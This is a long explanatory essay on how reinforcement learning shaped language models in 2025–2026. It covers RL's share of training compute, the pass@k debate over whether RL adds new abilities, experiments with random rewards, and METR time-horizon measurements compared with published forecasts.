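xAI reported closing the gap within two months. Its *Grok 4* (2025) described RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). xAI had collected checkable problems from many fields beyond mathematics and coding, and it credited new infrastructure and algorithms with making the training six times as compute-efficient. At the launch, it showed a chart comparing the stages of training, which TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) summarised as showing that xAI had used equal compute for RL and pretraining, a first for the industry.

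xAI put Grok 4's RL compute at ten times Grok 3's, a figure that Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, singled out as the striking number of the launch. If pretraining stayed about the same size between the two models, then RL had gone from a tenth of pretraining to parity in a single generation. This fits Epoch AI's expectation of rapid convergence, though it came from one company's own chart.

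In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a company could still get huge gains by spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million, and that developers were working to raise this to hundreds of millions. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that all of Grok 4's training cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements are vague. Half of that would be $245 million for RL, so by this estimate xAI reached the hundreds of millions about six months after Amodei wrote.

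R1's additional training cost roughly 5% as much as training its base model, V3. DeepSeek later disclosed that training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the training examples took 147,000 GPU-hours in total, worth $294,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI puts the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. Its May 2025 analysis had used 20% instead of 5%, based on Erdil's estimate that RL had generated about 2 trillion tokens. The settings DeepSeek has since published show that R1-Zero, the more expensive of the two runs, generated far fewer. Even if all 5.3 million attempts had hit the length limit, they would have totaled only about 0.2 trillion tokens.

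| Model | RL cost relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | under 1% | GPU-hours disclosed by Nvidia |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 5% | DeepSeek's costs and Epoch AI's figure for V3 |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | xAI's launch presentation |

The first two models needed only a little RL because they had already been trained to imitate chains of thought from other reasoning models, R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. A low share in the table therefore doesn't mean that RL contributed little to the final abilities, since some of the RL happened at another company.

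### What replaced these models, and RL's share in 2026

Newer models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI has deprecated o1 and removed o3 from ChatGPT. When it launched o3, it announced that it would merge its reasoning models with its general-purpose GPT line, and GPT-5 followed later in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, GPT-5 still used the same base model as o1 and o3, GPT-4o. Newer generations have overtaken GPT-5 as well. Interconnects lists DeepSeek V4, GLM 5, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo Flash as the freely downloadable models whose training recipes mattered in 2026.

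Later models have continued to use RL. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that, like R1-Zero, began RL without having seen worked chains of thought. Its developers pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, then ran RL for thousands of steps in separate branches for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. As in the o1 charts, accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute. The model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, so that exam can measure little further progress.

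The fraction of training compute that now goes to RL is much less certain. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives some of the clearest recent costs: $2.6 million for RL on the larger Pro model and $0.9 million on the smaller Flash model. The Pro figure is almost nine times what DeepSeek spent on R1 and more than 40% of the estimated cost of V3. That percentage is not Xiaomi's own RL share, which depends on what the company spent on pretraining.

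Generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the Pro model's bill, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for the remaining 12.7%. Grading came to about $330,000, more than the entire cost of R1. DeepSeek's fixed rules could check a mathematics answer without a large model, but checking becomes a serious expense as developers move to work that is harder to judge.

RL has grown from a small addition into a major part of training compute, and at least one developer has claimed parity with pretraining. The evidence does not establish that parity is the norm in late 2026, and it is not obvious that developers should aim for it. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that pretraining should get the largest share of a fixed budget, although RL's share should rise as pretraining improves. Real language models may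 behave differently, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied RL in isolation from the pretraining before it.

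## 2025 to 2026: does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw out existing ones?

Nearly everything a language model writes during RL follows patterns it learned in pretraining. If RL only makes a base model's best answers more frequent, the gains must stop once the model gives its best answer every time. Further progress would then require a better base model, so more RL compute alone could not keep progress exponential. Since April 2025, researchers have tested whether RL is limited in this way, mainly by giving models many attempts at the same problem before and after RL.

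### One attempt or a hundred

Their usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. After RL, the model always solves the first problem and never solves the second, so it scores 50% on both measures. That is ten times the base model's score with one attempt, but the base model scores higher with 14 or more.

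Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the sample include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Pass@k estimates how much RL could draw out of a model without teaching it anything new. A high pass@k doesn't make a model useful, because someone still has to find the right answer among the k attempts.

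### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with the base models they were trained from. For mathematics, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's o1 and o3 could not be included because their base models are not public.

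With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models solved more problems than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 problems and no others.

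More training widened the base model's lead at pass@256. Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 on the test problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. The base model's pass@256 on the test problems was 69.1%.

They concluded that current RL methods don't extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k, as one would expect if the solutions contained methods that the base model lacked.

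The claim that base models "consistently" overtake RL-trained ones is slightly too strong. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models beat the base model at 256 attempts, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Even if the base model does limit what RL can achieve, the trained models were far below that limit. On the 821 test problems, no algorithm got pass@1 above 28.3%, more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A method that closed this gap would produce a much better model without adding any new ability.

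### How many right answers are lucky guesses?

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem at least once. Language models don't guess at random, but a flawed solution can still end in the right number, and the chance of this happening at least once grows with the number of attempts, k.

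Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model had found a right answer to 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a school-arithmetic benchmark, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On the AIME, the count was five out of six, after they set aside one unclear case. The base models also caught up on programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because a program has to pass every test.

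*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion by counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A smaller model distilled from a later version of R1 judged each solution's reasoning several times. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model caught up with its RL-trained version on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the RL-trained model stayed ahead by the stricter count on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement even by the stricter count.

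The two checks give different results for the AIME, but Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a handful of problems, from a smaller model. The automated judge is itself a reasoning model, and it may accept the long, careful style that RL encourages more readily than a base model's rougher work. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand but could not check them all. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports a manual check of a random sample, in which valid reasoning supported most correct answers, especially at large k.

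Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect RL to improve reasoning even when it scores only the final answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The mean reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. Under GRPO, a sound attempt then has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, about +1.5, and a flawed one about −0.4, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This argument is consistent with the view that RL only draws out existing abilities, because the model already produced some sound attempts before training.

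### ProRL: training for longer

In May 2025, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA presented the main reply to Yue and colleagues, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA team's view was that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model had begun to explore properly. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. To keep it exploring, the researchers penalised it for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, but periodically reset the reference so that the model could keep changing. They reported that this expanded the range of problems the model could solve, mostly in areas where it had been weak before.

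The starting point was one of the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, so it was not strictly a base model.

Four researchers who had worked on ProRL then helped test the claim with far more attempts in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). ProRL and its starting model were each given up to 16,384 attempts at puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. Eight other tasks followed the same pattern.

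ProRL kept its lead over the starting model on three tasks, even at the highest number of attempts: planning how to move boxes to their targets, finding the rule behind a row of coloured cells, and colouring a larger graph. On three other tasks, the starting model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. In a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

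Across all benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved within the limit on attempts, 39 of them outside mathematics. But it failed on 175 questions that the starting model had solved. These losses outnumbered the gains for all eight trained models that Wu and colleagues examined, although the difference was small for some, such as 23 losses against 16 gains.

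The starting model's failure on the 48 questions doesn't prove that it could never have solved them. A model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.04%, at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so it could in principle produce any answer. By that standard, though, RL could never add an ability to anything. AlphaGo Zero's random network also gave every legal move some probability, and nobody would say that it could already play Go. In practice, it matters whether RL makes solutions common that were too rare to find, as ProRL did on a few tasks.

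### Gains from random rewards

If RL mostly brings out existing habits, it might do so even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers.

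Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in GRPO itself. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that the model picks 5% of the time can rise to at most 6%, but a token at 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, so the limit never stops it from rising. The limit therefore restrains increases in rare choices but not in common ones. One common choice in this model was to write computer code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Under random and other uninformative rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to more than 90%, and this model's answers were more often correct when they included code.

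The same treatment often either had no effect on Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, or made them worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. That fits another explanation, that Qwen had seen the older test problems in pretraining. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on faulty rewards switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

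The cause is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect to changes in how varied the model's output is. It also argues that the problems it used for training do not appear in Qwen's listed sources, but this doesn't settle whether Qwen had memorised the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens as well. Training results differed greatly depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and this was also true for Llama and OLMo-2. The instruction alone may be enough to bring out useful behaviour, which random updates can then reinforce.

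Part of the apparent gain may also come from low starting scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, so when an experiment starts from an awkward format, some of the improvement attributed to RL can come from overcoming that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that an RL-trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

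A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a new reward or algorithm taught the model anything. The same problem affects the evidence that reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities. If Qwen has memorized some test answers, it will produce them given enough attempts, which would inflate the base model's pass@k in comparisons like those of Yue and colleagues. This objection applies less to their results for Llama and for recent programming problems.

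Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, tried to measure how much of the gain from RL comes from habits the model already has. They took a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and, without using any answers or rewards, found the direction in which a small change to its parameters would affect its output most. Moving the parameters in that direction made the model's answers four times as long and raised its accuracy by 13.8 points, though the researchers needed an RL-trained copy to know how far to move. A 40-step RL run raised accuracy by 26.4 points. Changes along six such directions accounted for about 60% of that improvement, and adding the remaining changes recovered nearly all the rest.

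That 60% is probably higher than it would be in most training runs. Qwen3 had already learned to think at length, and the experiment began by turning this off with an empty thinking section in the prompt, so training had an obvious habit to restore. Even so, a substantial part of the gain came from other changes, including getting better at recovering from errors.

### Transfer and coverage in 2026

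RL does not necessarily narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and sampled 1,024 attempts at each test question. The table gives the percentages for Qwen before and after RL.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
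|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet (moving boxes) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

Pass@1 rose on every benchmark, while pass@1024 fell on three and rose on three. Some of these changes mean little. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would find 99% of the answers within 16 attempts, and the base model's perfect score is not evidence that it understands science. Pass@1024 fell on AIME 2024 and rose on AIME 2025 because of four problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved one problem three times and another once in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved neither. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two problems that the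 base model had missed, one of them only once.

Other changes are too large to be chance. In one BoxNet puzzle, the original Gemma model failed all 1,024 times and the trained one succeeded 749 times. Qwen got worse at one CodeContests problem after Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to its training. The base model had solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, using a fast method based on sorting, but every program the trained model wrote for it was too slow.

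Training on mathematics also changed the models' performance on other tasks, but the effects differed by model. On a planning test, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, while Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of software tool use, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. In one failure, Qwen made the correct request to a tool, then invented further exchanges and repeated the request.

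Imitation produced larger gains and larger losses than RL. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen on a stronger model's solutions, it scored 63.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% after RL in the same evaluation. But its score on CodeContests fell from 21.0% to 11.9%. Imitation also made Gemma worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. RL makes strategies that worked in training more likely, including on other kinds of problem. This can help the model solve new problems that need a strategy it rarely chose before, but it can also make the model fail on problems it used to solve, if training favoured a competing strategy. In their mathematical model, either can happen without RL creating any new strategy.

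They also had a language model sort answers to 240 questions by strategy. After RL, the average number of strategies the model used in 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is a loose test of novelty, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

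### New combinations of old skills

A model can be able to perform every step of a task and still almost never complete it. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier tasks raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the task about 59% of the time. The model can then usually do a task it almost never completed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

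Experiments with small tasks support this possibility. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They found that RL helped models generalise to new combinations in ways that pass@k does not reveal. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes similar work in which a model already had the separate skills, learned to combine them through RL, and then did so in new settings. But it also cites experiments in which RL mainly made models more reliable on familiar kinds of problem, and poor planning kept them from solving less familiar ones.

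Combining skills matters most for agents, which act over many steps and see the result of each before choosing the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds of tool use. On tasks that required several dependent steps, the RL-trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, whereas in mathematics it usually shrinks. Training by imitation on the same data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, although Wu and colleagues had found that imitation preserved that range better than RL in mathematics.

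The base model still affects how much RL can improve performance. *Primitives and Paths* reports that models without useful reasoning habits improve less under identical training, and that further pretraining on text with many examples of those habits increases later gains from RL. Two base models with similar scores can therefore respond very differently to the same RL, and a developer who spends more on pretraining may also gain more from each RL run.

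## Autumn 2025: the forecast of continued exponential progress, and its record since

In September 2025, while researchers were still arguing over whether RL adds abilities, Julian Schrittwieser, who worked at Anthropic and had helped build AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, predicted that models would soon do a full day's work on their own. In his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, he compared talk of an AI plateau to the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when infections were doubling quickly from a low level but many politicians and journalists still treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility.

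### Why present weakness is not a ceiling

Schrittwieser described two mistakes people make when judging AI progress. Some see a model make errors in a program and conclude that models will never program well, although a few years earlier no model could have written the program. Others chat with two successive models, notice little difference and decide that progress has stopped. Conversation is a poor test of progress because the older model could already handle most of it.

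A model with a two-hour time horizon fails most tasks that take a person a full working day. But if time horizons double every seven months, models will reach eight hours in 14 months. Anyone who judges models by day-long tasks will therefore see mostly failures until shortly before models start to succeed.

Schrittwieser's first evidence was METR's trend. When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported the seven-month doubling in March, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The trend implied a horizon of roughly two hours by September, and GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes by then. METR had fitted the curve before GPT-5 came out, so this was a fair test.

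METR had also found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. An S-curve is harder to rule out because its early part looks like an exponential, and METR warns that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The record showed no sign of a ceiling but could not rule one out. The pandemic comparison has the same weakness, since epidemics eventually slow down.

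The second piece of evidence came from outside programming, from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work at least as good about 40% of the time, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 just under half the time. GPT-5 scored lower despite being slightly newer, which Schrittwieser attributed to its focus on consumers rather than to a slowdown.

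The essay predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

Schrittwieser called this a fairly conservative extrapolation, and his first date, mid-2026 for an eight-hour horizon, roughly fits that description. Eight hours was 1.8 doublings above GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. At the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, a model would reach eight hours in late August 2026, and at one every four months, in mid-March. Mid-2026 implies a doubling time of about six months, a little faster than the long-run trend.

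### Learning from experience

In an October 2025 interview on the MAD Podcast, Schrittwieser said pretraining and RL together would probably be enough to reach human-level performance on most productive work. Pretraining supplies the knowledge RL needs to start, and RL then corrects the model's own mistakes. On this view, the dispute over pass@k matters less than it seems, because developers can keep improving both stages.

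David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, had made a more radical case that April in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that developers had used up most of the best human text, and that copying people could not produce new discoveries. An agent's own experience, by contrast, provides better data as the agent improves. Their example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

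Silver and Sutton wanted agents to differ from chatbots in four ways:

- An agent would learn over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- It would act on the world through software, instruments and machines, as well as through text.
- Its rewards would come from measured results. A health agent might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a materials agent from the strength of a sample.
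- It would be free to reason in ways that people do not. A model that had imitated the thinking of 1,000 years ago, they noted, might have explained physics in religious terms.

The third change addresses a limitation of human ratings. When a rater scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the model can learn only what the rater already believes. Measured results remove this limit, but they arrive slowly. AlphaZero could play millions of games in a few hours, whereas a health agent may wait months to learn whether one piece of advice worked. Silver and Sutton expected agents to plan with a learned model of the world, as MuZero did, but MuZero needed years' worth of play.

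Companies adopted only part of this programme in the RL they used in 2025. Models trained on their own attempts, but on short, separate tasks, and they stopped learning once training ended. Sutton has since co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the founders' view that the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" and thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He is therefore not endorsing the forecast that current methods will keep progress exponential when he argues for learning from experience.

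### Greenblatt: better tasks are already part of the trend

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought even faster progress was plausible and that a large increase in RL could bring an eight-hour horizon by August, but this did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

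Some people replied that companies had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that capabilities would leap once they had good ones. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt argued that companies had probably been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so those improvements had already contributed to the observed trend. Companies would need further improvements just to keep it going. Greenblatt added that moving staff onto building environments would take them from other work that was probably almost as useful.

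Greenblatt thinks a smooth trend is the sum of many advances, each of which seems, to the people working on it, big enough to break the trend. Only about two advances in 20 years may have actually broken it: deep learning at scale, beginning with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly the pretraining of language models. That suggests roughly one break per decade, though Greenblatt acknowledges that with so few cases, this rate is little more than a guess.

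Greenblatt doubted that companies could speed up much by fixing badly run training. Making training four times as efficient would be worth about half a year of progress, and a company whose largest run kept failing could train at a quarter of the scale until it solved the problems.

None of this meant that environments were unimportant. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic perhaps $6 billion. A twentieth of those budgets would be $1.5 billion and $300 million. For $1 billion, a company could buy:

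| Price per environment | Number of environments |
|---|---|
| $100, or about an hour of a software engineer's time | 10 million |
| $1,000 | 1 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 |

The cost of computing is another guide to a reasonable price for creating a task. A long attempt at a hard software task might cost $0.10 to $1, and a company might run 100 to 1,000 attempts, so training on one task would cost $10 to $1,000. Greenblatt argued that spending a similar amount to create the task could make sense, especially since later training runs can reuse it. Engineers can also produce many similar environments at once, which spreads the cost of careful work across them.

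Models might eventually speed up their own training by building the environments themselves. Greenblatt accepted that this loop could make progress faster than exponential, but expected it to develop gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. A new class of high-quality environments might take engineers a few days, so a model would need a horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to make one mostly on its own. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed that this was about three years away.

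The weak point in Greenblatt's argument is that "trend" is ambiguous. A doubling every four months would be much faster than the pace since 2019 but close to the pace in 2025. His figures showed that the rate was already changing, so even if progress continued without a break, it was unclear which rate it would follow.

### METR's measurements through 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing some that were flawed. The long-run doubling time was 196 days, close to the original seven months. But *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis posted soon afterwards on the forum LessWrong, reported a doubling about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those from 2025 alone. Some of the difference from Greenblatt's 135 days comes from the new tasks rather than new models.

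The 2026 models then extended the record. The first two estimates below use the older suite.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

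The intervals grew because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its software recalculates the horizon many times using random samples of the tasks, and the interval shows how much the result varies. When a model solves nearly everything except a few very long tasks, the horizon depends heavily on which of those few are in the sample. Many of these long tasks also lack a measured human time, so METR has to use an estimate. By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", and when METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

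In November, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

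A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, or slightly more than four doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken 29 months, but it took at most 15. The comparison is rough because the test suite changed, but only a very large error could account for the difference.

Flaws in the measure could still explain part of the acceleration. Around 2024, models passed through the easy stretch below 30 minutes that Fithian identified, which may have made progress look faster than it was. This can't explain the pace in 2026, when horizons were already many hours long. ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the recorded times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. Correcting for this could change the doubling time, but only METR has the data to check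 whether it happened.

### How the forecasts did

The prediction of eight-hour days came true early on the measure Schrittwieser used. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, and by May even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview did.

But few employers would say a model can work autonomously for a day if it succeeds only half the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%. METR later lowered the 14-hour figure, which was an early estimate. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through Todd's two figures, would put the 90% horizon at about 13 minutes. Reliability matters less when a user can easily check the result, as with code that has good tests, and much more when a mistake is expensive or hard to spot.

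The second prediction also came true on the benchmark it was based on. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that experts rated GPT-5.2's work on GDPval as good as or better than a professional's in 71% of comparisons. But GDPval gives the model a complete brief and grades a single finished product, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even a benchmark built this carefully is a poor guide to when AI can do a job. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

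Epoch AI is one small research organisation, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam compared a horizon projected from benchmark scores, 26.7 hours for September 2026, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their models. The projection was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The two kinds of horizon measure slightly different things, but a gap that large is a strong reason not to equate a week-long horizon with a week of ordinary work. With the year almost over, the prediction that models would match experts "across many industries" has come true for well-specified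 assignments but not for whole jobs. The third prediction, for the end of 2027, is not yet due.

More cautious forecasters underestimated progress on METR's measure. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The November figure of a working week is at the upper end of that range. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

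Greenblatt had expected models to complete half of all month-long, easily checked tasks in about three years, around September 2028. Going from week-long to month-long tasks takes only two more doublings, which at 3.6 months each would happen in mid-2027. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how Greenblatt's view changed after Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations. With moderately sophisticated supporting software, models had completed some checkable projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. Greenblatt underestimated the pace, but the argument about environments could still be right, since the extra speed may have come from elsewhere.

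### The slowdown that some expected in 2026

*METR Time Horizons* had predicted that time horizons would not keep growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that the extra growth would fade once RL took up a sizable share of training compute, the limit that Epoch AI had described in 2025. Growth would slow during 2026 and fully return to doubling every seven months in 2027, although one of its charts showed the return as early as the end of 2026.

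Models would have kept their earlier gains after such a slowdown. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 116, compared with about 11 for doubling every seven months, so models would stay roughly ten times, or two years, ahead of the old trend. The analysis also noted that progress should soon slow if Toby Ord was right that longer thinking, rather than RL itself, had produced most of the recent gains.

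For a while, the 80% horizon seemed to support the prediction. One reader of the analysis saw it stagnate after GPT-4, grow quickly as RL scaled up, and then return to its earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown. Others suspected that noise was inflating the 50% estimates for recent models, since the two measures had previously risen together. Todd likewise found Opus 4.6 slightly above trend at 50% and on or slightly below it at 80%.

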